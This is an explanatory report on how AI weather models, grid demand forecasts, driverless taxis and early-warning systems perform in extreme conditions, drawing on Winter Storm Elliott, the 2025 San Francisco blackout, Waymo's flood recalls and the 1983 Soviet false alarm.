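AI ensembles now predict the paths of tropical cyclones better than the European physics ensemble does. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested this on storms from several seasons. For each storm, they turned an ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and checked how much probability lay at the storm's true position. On 41 storms from 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, did better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of them, and GenCast did better for 78%.

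Both AI models still underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. This may be partly because their training data, ERA5, itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. Fine-tuning the models on the more detailed HRES analysis reduced the error but did not remove it. Both are general weather models that predict conditions across a global grid, so a system built for cyclones could still forecast intensity better. But an emergency planner should not assume that a model with excellent storm tracks is equally good on wind speed.

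Other extremes show a similar split. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022 and lowered temperatures by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the physics models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models did not reproduce the sudden drop in temperature at the front. The researchers suspected that the AI models had learned the usual speed of such fronts, which happened to be right this time, and that the same reliance on usual behaviour made them miss what was exceptional about this one.

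### Combining physics and AI

Hybrid systems keep a physics-based component and use AI to correct or guide it. In some, a physics model makes the forecast and a machine learning model corrects its typical errors or adds local detail. In others, an AI model predicts the large-scale weather and a detailed physics model forecasts the weather within a region. Messori and colleagues cite a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China, in which a regional physics model took the weather at its edges from either Pangu-Weather or an American global physics model. It gave useful forecasts of extreme rainfall up to 8.5 days ahead with Pangu-Weather, compared with 3 days with the global physics model.

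Messori and colleagues found that hybrids consistently improved on physics models alone, but this does not guarantee better forecasts of records. In the 2022 heat test, simple post-processing improved the physics ensemble's Brier score but made it forecast too many records instead of too few, probably because the correction assumed a bell curve that did not fit the hottest days. Wessel and colleagues also tested NeuralGCM, which builds learned components into a physics-based model. It beat the physics ensemble on most thresholds for air temperature about 1.5 km above sea level, but its lead on records was small enough to be due to chance.

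Messori and colleagues conclude in their review that physics models keep their advantage on record-breaking events. The review appeared in November 2026, after the studies by Wessel and colleagues and by Van Velthoven and colleagues, but it leaves both out because it covers only journal papers. Of its 73 papers, only a handful deal explicitly with records, and only Zhang and colleagues test them systematically and globally. The review's conclusion therefore applies mainly to AI models that produce a single forecast. For heat and cold, the newer AI ensembles have probably overtaken the physics ensemble, at least as it stood in 2022. The evidence on wind is mixed, and a single year contains few truly exceptional events of any kind.

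Which forecast is more useful also depends on what a mistake costs. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison of HRES with the European Centre's own AI model, AIFS, on extreme temperature and wind. HRES caught more of the extremes, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage it prevents. Where protection is expensive, AIFS was more valuable because it raised fewer false alarms.

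An ensemble lets users make this choice themselves. If a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* when the event occurs, it is worth taking when the probability of the event is above *C*/*L*. Suppose calling in extra staff costs a hospital £10,000 and would prevent £200,000 of harm in record heat. The hospital should call them in whenever the chance of a record is above 5%. This rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. In the 2022 test, heat records occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physics ensemble predicted. If that ratio applied to every forecast, a stated chance of 4% would really be about 6%, and the hospital would not call in extra staff when it should.

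## Forecasting electricity demand and supply in grid emergencies

Grid operators use weather forecasts to predict electricity demand, but the demand forecast can be wrong even when the temperature forecast is right. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and many power plants take hours or days to start, so operators must decide in advance which ones to run. To do this, they forecast demand, wind and solar output, and how many plants will break down. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, uses a ten-day forecast to decide how much power to buy for the next day and which plants to run (TVA, 2023).

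PJM runs the grid for more than 65 million people in the eastern United States. Its report on a 2022 storm, reproduced in Kentucky Power's *KPCO Response to Show Cause Order*, describes how it forecasts demand:

1. Three weather companies send hourly forecasts for 28 weather stations, starting six days ahead. PJM averages them, giving more weight to the companies that have performed better.
2. Several models, trained on three years of past data, each turn the weather into a demand forecast.
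3. PJM combines these into a weighted average and updates it every hour.
4. Staff adjust the next day's forecast by hand, with extra care over holidays.

Some demand models are statistical regressions, which fit a curve whose general shape an engineer has chosen. Others use machine learning, such as neural networks or boosted trees, to learn the shape from the data. Either kind can fail on a day unlike any in its records. In their accounts of the storms below, the operators do not make clear which kind they used, so their forecasting errors are not evidence against AI in particular.

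### The same error with different reserves

Reserves are the generating capacity an operator has available beyond its demand forecast. Suppose the operator of a hypothetical grid forecasts demand of 92,000 megawatts (MW), but actual demand is 100,000 MW, so the forecast is 8% too low. With reserves of 20% of the forecast, the operator has 110,400 MW available and 10,400 MW to spare. With reserves of 6%, it has only 97,520 MW and must cut off 2,480 MW of demand, about 2.5% of the total.

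Plants also break down. If *D* is actual demand, *F* the forecast, *r* the reserves as a fraction of the forecast, and *o* the fraction of capacity that fails, then

shortage = *D* − *F*(1 + *r*)(1 − *o*), whenever this is above zero

With an accurate forecast and 20% reserves, the grid can lose 16.7% of its capacity before blackouts begin, but with the 8% underforecast it can lose only 9.4%. The same error is harmless on most days but causes blackouts when many plants fail. Extreme cold raises demand, forecast errors and plant failures together, which is the positive covariance between errors and stakes described earlier.

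Overforecasting demand usually does less harm than underforecasting it, because it mainly wastes fuel and money. Operators therefore tend to forecast high on purpose, as Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG Energy told S&P Global (2023).

### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

Many grid operators aim to keep errors in their demand forecasts within about 3%. PJM missed that target for its daily peak on only one day between 1 and 23 December 2022, according to the official *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) by FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Then Arctic air swept across the country just before Christmas. The inquiry examined 64 forecasts of peak demand, made by eight operators one to four days ahead, and only eight were too high. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December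 and 8.51% for 24 December.

The table compares some forecasts with the actual peaks. The PJM forecast for 24 December comes from Sotkiewicz, and PJM's actual peak is calculated from the stated error. ERCOT runs the grid for most of Texas, and MISO runs one that stretches from the Midwest to the Gulf Coast.

| Operator and date | Forecast a day ahead | Actual peak | Underforecast |
|---|---|---|---|
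| ERCOT, 22 December | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | 8% |
| MISO, 23 December | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | 6% |
| PJM, 23 December | 127,000 MW | 136,010 MW | 7% |
| PJM, 24 December | 119,745 MW | about 131,000 MW | 9% |

ERCOT (2023) reports that its operating reserves in Texas never fell below 4,052 MW, well above the 2,300 MW at which it declares the first level of emergency. PJM came close to cutting off customers because plants failed so quickly, even though it had planned for about 158,000 MW of capacity, 24% more than its forecast. Several utilities in the Southeast had to cut off more than 5,400 MW of customer demand in total.

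The larger forecasting failure was in supply, and a better demand model would not have fixed it. At the worst point, unexpected outages had removed 90,500 MW of generation from the eastern grid, about ten times PJM's demand error on 23 December. PJM had allowed for the average rate of breakdowns in past cold spells and relied on plant owners' figures for what their equipment could withstand. FERC and NERC found that more than three-quarters of the units that failed because of freezing did so at temperatures above their documented limits.

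The errors in Texas had a different cause. ERCOT had recently updated its forecasting software, and the new version subtracted the usual holiday fall in demand twice. Staff noticed that the forecasts were too low and switched to backup models from outside suppliers, whose forecasts were also too low, but by less. Itron, the software's supplier, told S&P Global that the software was not at fault and that ERCOT had not had time to test the changes thoroughly. This mistake in setting up the model would have caused errors on a mild Christmas too.

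### Why demand changes in extreme cold

A *backcast* reruns a demand model after the event with the actual temperatures. Any remaining error comes from something other than the temperature forecast. FERC and NERC report that operators who ran backcasts for Winter Storm Elliott still got demand wrong.

One reason is electric heating. In mild cold, a heat pump draws heat from the outside air efficiently. In severe cold, it needs a backup electric resistance heater, which uses much more power. In homes with heat pumps, hourly demand at −10°F (−23°C) can be up to four times as high as at freezing. A model trained only on mild winters might extrapolate their gradual rise in demand and forecast too little. But demand levels off once every heater is running at full power, so a model that extrapolates the steeper rise will then forecast too much.

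How fast the temperature falls also affects demand. Temperatures in parts of PJM's region fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours. Heaters that normally switch on and off had to run constantly to keep homes warm, so demand could be higher than at the same temperature after gradual cooling.

Most of the operators in the inquiry trained their models on only three years of data. One faced temperatures three standard deviations below its normal December lows, and MISO found no December day in its records with temperatures close to those it expected for 23 December. Such input shifts force a model to extrapolate. The holiday also brought a relationship shift. Operators expected demand to drop as usual when businesses closed, but did not see that drop in the extreme cold.

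PJM's peak demand of 136,010 MW was not among its ten highest winter peaks and almost exactly matched the peak it had expected for an average winter. But the combination of a holiday, a weekend and a sudden freeze was unusual. Checking that demand was within the range of the training data would therefore not have warned PJM that its model was unreliable under these conditions.

Customers can also change their behaviour in response to the emergency. During Elliott, PJM called on companies that had promised to cut their customers' demand when asked. They had said they could cut 4,336 MW on 23 December and 7,400 MW the next day, but delivered only 1,100 MW and 2,400 MW, according to Utility Dive. An operator that subtracts the promised cuts from its demand forecast could therefore forecast too little demand.

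### The demand nobody measured in Texas in 2021

Forced cuts hide how much electricity people would have used. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, the grid operator ERCOT cut off about 20,000 MW of demand, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. Estimates of deaths connected to the outages range from just over 200 to more than 800. The official inquiry attributed the plant failures to equipment that owners had not prepared for the cold and to problems with natural gas supply, and did not cite AI as a cause.

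The highest hourly demand that ERCOT met was 69,812 MW. In its backcast, ERCOT estimates that demand would have reached 76,819 MW without the power cuts, about 10% more. That estimate comes from a model, so nobody can calculate a true forecast error for the hours with the largest cuts. It is also unclear what kind of model produced the original forecasts.

The missing demand can bias a retrained model. If a developer adds the hours of forced cuts to the training data without correction, the model learns that demand falls in extreme cold, and its next forecast could be too low just when supplies are short. Replacing the recorded demand for those hours with backcast estimates is better, but the new model then inherits the old model's assumptions about demand in conditions for which neither model has real data.

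Voluntary cuts raise the same problem. ERCOT (2026) estimates that large customers reduced their use by almost 9,000 MW during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, including about 4,200 MW by oil and gas operations and 4,100 MW by cryptocurrency miners. Without those cuts, the peak would have been 84,558 MW. A forecast from a model trained on recorded demand would be about 11% too low if the same customers didn't cut their use next time.

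### Winter Storm Fern, January 2026

Grid operators overestimated demand during Winter Storm Fern. On 22 January, PJM forecast a record of about 147,000 MW for the morning of 27 January. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) gives the storm's actual peak as 140,049 MW, on 29 January, so the forecast was at least 5% too high. PJM had started from its previous winter record of about 144,000 MW and added roughly 2,000 MW for growth in demand and 2,000 MW for colder weather. But after allowing for wind, 27 January was 6°F (about 3°C) warmer than forecast. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that demand in Texas was also lower than forecast, partly because of cloud cover.

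School and office closures also reduced demand in PJM's region. PJM must publish its next-day forecast by 1 p.m., but schools usually announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., and the morning peak begins at about 7 a.m. The announcements come in many formats and are hard to convert into megawatts. PJM says remote work has made closures more common. The 2020 lockdowns also closed schools and offices, but they lasted much longer, so forecasters had time to learn the new pattern.

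The gas market made it harder to wait for a better forecast. PJM had to decide by 9 a.m. on Friday 23 January which gas plants would run from Saturday until the following Tuesday. Overestimating demand meant paying for plants it didn't need, but the extra capacity protected it against breakdowns, which disabled about 13% of generation during the storm. In September 2026, FERC reported no significant disruption to the grid in that winter's storms but still listed better demand forecasting among the improvements needed.

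PJM's average forecast error for January hid larger errors late in the month. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives the average error at peak hours in January as 1.87%. For 26–30 January, Enverus, a company that sells competing forecasts, puts PJM's day-ahead error across all hours at 3.89% and its own at 1.83%. Enverus chose this single week, so the comparison is weak evidence that its model would do better in the next storm. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who has worked for FERC, had already told S&P Global after Elliott that "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

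Price forecasts can fail even when demand forecasts are accurate. The most expensive plant needed to meet demand usually sets the price of power, so the same demand can produce a much higher price when gas is expensive. During Fern, gas at many trading points in the eastern US cost well over $100 per million British thermal units, and prices in New York and New England approached $300. A model trained when gas was cheap would have learned a relationship between demand and power prices that no longer held. Errors in demand forecasts can add to the problem, because buyers who expect a shortage bid up the price of power for the next day. Enverus reports that day-ahead prices at one of PJM's main trading hubs ended up far above prices on the day of delivery.

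### What operators do about it

Operators can run a demand model on each member of an ensemble weather forecast to get a range of possible demand, then schedule enough plants for the high end. FERC and NERC recommend considering a wider range of outcomes several days before a storm, including plant failures and trouble at neighbouring grids. But if every scenario uses the same demand model, the range of demand leaves out that model's errors, and the Elliott backcasts suggest that it would then be too narrow.

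For wind and solar power, an operator can choose a deliberately cautious forecast. On 22 December 2022, ERCOT stopped using its middle forecast and switched to one that it expected actual output to exceed 80% of the time. This underestimated wind power, but the middle forecast would have slightly overestimated it during that evening's peak. Solar output still fell short of the cautious forecast, though by less than it would have fallen short of the middle one. ERCOT does not state what kind of models produced these forecasts, but it gives their average errors:

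| Forecast | Error during Elliott | Error in all of December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, a day ahead | 5.07% | 3.6% |
| Wind, an hour ahead | 2.83% | 1.9% |
| Solar, a day ahead | 2.72% | 3.23% |
| Solar, an hour ahead | 2.55% | 2.53% |

Wind forecast errors were about one and a half times as large as in the whole month, while solar errors barely changed or fell. Some of the difference in wind may be due to the use of a cautious forecast, which sacrifices accuracy for safety.

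Staff can also correct the demand forecast by hand. Two utilities, one in Kentucky and one in South Carolina, added a margin for model error and had the most accurate forecasts of the eight operators for 24 December. PJM's staff had mixed results. On 22 December, they raised the next day's forecast from 124,600 MW to 127,000 MW, which helped but was not enough. The next morning, they saw demand running below the forecast, attributed this to the holiday and assumed that the effect would last into 24 December, but demand then surged. People can therefore make the same kind of error as a model in a crisis. A fixed margin is not reliable either, since one that helped in Elliott would have made the overforecast in Fern worse.

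Retraining on recent data helps with lasting changes, such as a long lockdown or new data centres, but does much less for a four-day storm. A short training window also discards rare events. PJM's winter record before Elliott dated from February 2015, so a model trained only on the three years before Elliott would have had no data from it. After a mild autumn, a model that gives most weight to recent weeks may be relying on data with little cold weather. PJM's *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists demand modelling for the season's first cold spell, in December 2025, as a challenge.

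A grid operator could keep the most extreme days in the training data permanently and adjust them for later changes, such as population growth and new heating systems. Those adjustments would be uncertain, but without these days the model would have no data on severe cold. To check whether the old days help, the operator could hold out one storm at a time and compare forecasts of it from models trained with and without the other extreme days.

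## Driverless cars in blackouts, floods and emergency scenes

A blackout can also disrupt AI systems that don't run the grid. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of its traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of cars there. Its software could handle a dark traffic light, but the cars sometimes stopped and sent a confirmation request to staff, and that evening they sent more requests than the staff could answer. A test of the driving software alone would not have revealed this problem.

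### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car first asks *remote assistance*, a team of people who can approve a manoeuvre or supply information but do not steer. The car stays where it is until someone answers, which usually happens quickly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

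The first signals failed at about noon. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities commission that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals for several hours. At about 3 p.m., it recalled some cars because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and the helpers fell behind. Waymo suspended rides at 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to depots.

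Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area and had 1,593 stoppages. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, which numbered at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

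*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, describes the same evening. Emergency operators received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

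A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew heading to a burning building. At 5:32, the city had messaged companies to avoid that area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold. A third Waymo had been in the way when firefighters arrived at the substation fire at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests.

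The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., when Waymo had stopped offering rides but its cars were still on the streets.

### Why the figures do not give a failure rate

Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the 1,593 stoppages by this figure would not give the failure rate at dark signals, because some stoppages happened far from any dark signal, in ordinary traffic jams or behind other stationary vehicles. A car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then drove on could also appear in both counts. The stoppages cover the blackout area over 11 hours, but Waymo does not define the area or hours for the crossings.

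The 1,593 stoppages average about two for each of the 829 cars, but not every car stopped twice, since one could log several stoppages and another none. The SFCTA mistook stoppages for cars when it wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

A useful failure rate would be the share of arrivals at dark signals that led to a wait of more than two minutes. The harm from these waits would depend on where and how long each car waited. Waymo has not published those details, and it treats its regular stoppage reports as confidential. It argues that only an expert reviewing each case can tell whether the car really needed help. The city responds that its staff and the company should review the cases together.

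### How a small request becomes a long wait

Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote helpers can clear 20 requests a minute. If cars send 10 a minute at even intervals, nobody waits. If a blackout raises the rate to 30, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait half an hour.

In general, if cars send *a* requests a minute, helpers clear *c*, and *a* is larger than *c*, then after *t* minutes

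backlog = (*a* − *c*) × *t*, and wait for the newest request = backlog / *c*

The service fails because too many cars request help at once, even though the helpers are as fast and accurate as usual and each request is justified if the junction is unclear. Daily averages would hide this risk. Suppose the helpers can handle 20 requests a minute. If they received 30 a minute for one hour and 10 a minute for the other 23, they would be overloaded for that hour but receive only 54% of the requests they could handle in a day.

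Delays also continue after the surge ends. If requests fall back to 10 a minute after that hour, helpers clear the backlog at 10 a minute, which takes another hour. This may partly explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after the suspension, although cars returning to depots also had to cross dark junctions.

A real queue would soon stop growing at a constant rate, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The backlog therefore cannot exceed the number of cars on the road, and a backlog of 600 would be nearly three-quarters of the fleet in the blackout area. However, stationary cars cause congestion, which can lead other cars to request help.

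Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. An earthquake could also cut communications between the cars and their helpers. *c* would then be zero, and any car that needed an answer would wait until someone came to move it.

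The company can reduce *a* or increase *c*. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) describes this as a choice between better technology and more remote emergency staff. In the example, the queue would stop growing if the company prevented a third of the requests or hired 50% more helpers. The extra helpers would have little to do on most days.

Waymo mainly chose to reduce its cars' requests for human help. Its product director told a city hearing that it can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there can cross dark junctions without asking (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. Letting cars cross without asking should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check in the conditions it was meant for. Whether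 this is worthwhile depends on how often the helpers had stopped a car from making a dangerous crossing, which Waymo has not disclosed.

Waymo told the same hearing that it had started sorting problems by urgency. This does not shorten the total wait, but it can let the company help a car that is blocking an ambulance before one that is blocking nobody. Sorting helps only if the company knows which cars are urgent, and on 20 December the people who knew were waiting on hold. According to the SFCTA, Waymo also attributed slow answers on the hotline to the surge in requests.

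Outsiders cannot do the queue calculation for a real fleet because companies have withheld the figures it requires. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car. US senator Ed Markey asked seven driverless car companies how often their remote operators intervene, and all refused to say, according to his letter to the federal road safety regulator (Markey, 2026). A city deciding whether to trust such a service needs at least three numbers: how many requests each car sends in a blackout, how long an operator takes to clear one, and how many operators are available at the worst hour. A hospital that sends its model's doubtful cases to a senior nurse should collect the same figures on referrals, review time and staffing.

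### Floods and smoke

More helpers would probably not have prevented the accident in San Antonio, Texas, on 20 April 2026, when a flood swept an empty Waymo into a creek. The car had come to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo told the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The car perceived the danger but misjudged how to respond.

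Waymo recalled 3,791 cars without taking them to a garage. It had already used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall report in May. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the problem to the lack of a rule telling the car to stop for water, but the cause field in the recall report is blank.

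The temporary fix needed enough warning to work. On 20 May, more than 2 inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued an alert. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that one of its cars needed recovery and "a handful" of others got stuck for a while. One of those that got stuck was carrying a journalist from the newspaper. It got stuck three times, once after driving into a flooded road at normal speed, and her 20-minute journey took two and a half hours. Waymo said official alerts were only one of its inputs, but the others evidently did not keep its cars out of the water. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already done so in San Antonio.

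On 20 June 2026, in Las Vegas (Quartz, 2026), an empty driverless taxi from Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no traffic cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 of its cars because the software might not detect heavy smoke, and released an update on 15 July, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026).

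Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. But the report does not give the number of times Zoox's cars had encountered heavy smoke, and a fleet of 105 may not have done so often.

### Rare for one car, routine for a fleet

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and cones. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* describes one such case involving an officer on the way to a mass shooting, and another in which an officer had to move a Waymo that was blocking the road to a gas explosion at an apartment building.

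The letter calls the inability to deal with emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", meaning the system lacks something it needs for its normal job. It rejects the label "edge case" for these scenes, a term engineers use for an unusual situation at the limits of what a system can handle.

Simple arithmetic supports the regulator. By May 2026, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to The Next Web. Spread over 3,791 cars, that is about 132 trips per car a week. If one trip in 10,000 passed an active emergency scene, each car would meet one about every 18 months, but the fleet would meet 50 a week. Even if the cars handled 99% of them correctly, they would mishandle one every two weeks.

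Emergency scenes are rare for any one car but not for a fleet with that many encounters, so the company cannot blame failures on a lack of data. It would collect about 2,600 real examples a year, which it could supplement with computer-generated scenes. It could also measure its failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires 299 trials without a failure, which would take this fleet six weeks.

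A company can learn about fire scenes by driving more, but it has to simulate or rehearse a citywide blackout to learn how its service would cope. A fleet ten times as large would encounter ten times as many burning buildings but no more blackouts, and each blackout would strand more cars and produce more requests at once. In April 2026, more than a hundred cars from Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, stopped in traffic during an outage in Wuhan.

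### Rules, drills and repeated repairs

NHTSA's letter is not binding. It "sets no defined performance standard", as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out. Instead, NHTSA asks companies to present solutions at meetings. A bill introduced in Congress that month would require the regulator to set minimum standards for dealing with first responders, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

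California approved rules in April 2026 that require driverless car companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). New rules in Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

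The 30-second rule directly addresses delays like the 53-minute call. It does less to get cars moved, because a company can answer at once and still have no one free to move the vehicle. An order to leave an area may also have no effect on a car that is stuck in traffic or itself waiting for a response.

San Francisco wants the state to make companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about them and update them as fleets grow. Companies would also try out the plans with the city in tabletop exercises and, where agencies request it, on real roads. These exercises would come closer to testing the whole service, and could have revealed the hotline problem before the blackout. The city reports that during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response.

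Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the rule-making needed to address. It said that its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already improved the service. Both claims may be true, but neither shows that the improved service can handle the next surge.

Waymo's past repairs give reason to doubt that later ones will work. *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after more than a dozen incidents in which they failed to recognise freeway construction zones or closed ramps. On 11 November, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways after three of them entered another construction zone. The state said this happened despite earlier restrictions and fixes, according to *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series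 of troubling incidents* (ABC News, 2026). Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

NHTSA is also examining whether a 2025 update stopped Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the reported incidents came after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), so the update did not fully solve the problem. It may still have helped, because almost a year had passed since the update and the cars may have met many more buses in that time. Developers can quickly check repairs for construction zones and school buses, which cars meet every day, but they may wait years to find out whether a repair for blackouts worked.

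The simplest response is to take the cars off the road before conditions get bad. On 18 November 2026, Waymo tracked an approaching storm and reduced its Bay Area fleet in advance, but did not pause service until about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). By then, several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets, Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). With more storms and very high tides forecast, the company stopped all Bay Area rides from 4 a.m. the following Monday, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

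Pausing service early prevents the queue, the flooded cars and the blocked ambulances. It works for storms that forecasters see coming, but not for a substation fire, an earthquake or a cloudburst like Atlanta's. It also leaves passengers to find another way to travel. That mattered little in November, when officials were asking people to avoid unnecessary journeys, but it would matter more in a city that relied on driverless cars for an evacuation.

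### Compared with human drivers

The Next Web article that criticises Waymo's performance in floods also acknowledges that its safety record over hundreds of millions of miles is statistically strong. Crash rates are the right measure for most of what a taxi does, but they miss most of the harm described here because stopping in front of an ambulance does not count as a crash.

The two kinds of harm can still be compared. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a city's driverless fleet covers 50 million miles a year and has two fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. The fleet then prevents 100 injury crashes a year, so one blackout a year would cancel that benefit only if it did as much harm as 100 such crashes. Three delayed emergency crews would probably not do that much harm, and San Francisco's filing does not report that the delays injured anyone. Hundreds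 of cars blocking evacuation routes after an earthquake might. Driverless cars can therefore be brittle in a crisis and still be safer than human drivers over the whole year.

Pausing service can also make a company's crash rate look misleadingly low. If the company withdraws its driverless cars before every storm, its record leaves out those hours, while an average for human drivers includes them. A fair comparison would use the same roads in the same weather and count the journeys that passengers made in other cars during the pause.

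Evidence on how human drivers coped with the same emergencies is thin. In San Francisco, Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the outage and the number of disabled signals, and police had to direct traffic by hand. One resident told Fortune that his Uber driver had to swerve through five Waymos at a junction to reach him. In Atlanta, a journalist's Waymo got stuck in the deeper right lane under a bridge while she saw other cars pass in the shallower left lane. A human Uber driver eventually collected her. These anecdotes favour the human drivers, but they leave out drivers who did badly, and people also drive into floodwater and sometimes drown.

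The number of human drivers who blocked an emergency vehicle on 20 December is also unknown. The rise from six reported incidents to 42 shows that driverless cars caused more trouble than on an ordinary Saturday, but not whether they caused more than the same number of human drivers would have.

Human drivers are easier to clear out of the way, because they usually move when a firefighter waves at them. When hand signals fail with a driverless car, San Francisco's firefighters have to speak to the company through the car's intercom, and may then have to move the car themselves. But a driverless fleet has an advantage before a storm, because one company can keep all its cars off the road, which no mayor can do with a city's drivers.

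## Military systems in wartime conditions they were not built on

An enemy army will look for the conditions in which a military system performs worst and try to create them, whereas a storm does not target a driverless car's weak points. Armies also spend most of their time at peace, so their records contain few examples of combat against the enemy they will face. Once fighting starts, people may have only minutes to check a system's output.

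Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model for recognising vehicles is wrong 5% of the time in nine kinds of conditions and 60% of the time in a tenth. If all ten are equally common, its average error rate is 10.5%. If an enemy discovers the tenth and can create it at will, the error rate is 60%. In general, if *p(z)* is how often condition *z* occurs and *e(z)* is the error rate in that condition, then

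average error = the sum of *p(z)* × *e(z)* over all conditions

Unlike a natural disaster, an enemy deliberately shifts the distribution of conditions, *p(z)*, towards those where the system's error rate, *e(z)*, is highest. Worst-group error is therefore a better guide to wartime performance than average error, provided that testers included the group of conditions the enemy will choose. Real enemies usually do less damage than this worst case, because they have to find the weakness and spend resources exploiting it.

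Two well-documented failures from before modern AI did not even need an enemy. Sunlight probably caused one, and friendly aircraft set off the other.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm.

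The satellites detected the hot gases of a missile launch. Engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up, and high clouds could then reflect sunlight toward the satellite. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) inferred this explanation from the geometry in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. If they are right, the viewing angle, which reduced false signals on most days, greatly increased them on the day of the false alarm.

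The system gave its warning the highest reliability rating. According to Chatham House, a British policy institute, this made Petrov more suspicious, because he did not think the warning could be that reliable in those conditions. He also knew ground radar showed no missiles, and he doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with only five. He had spent weeks debugging the main computer. Even so, he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

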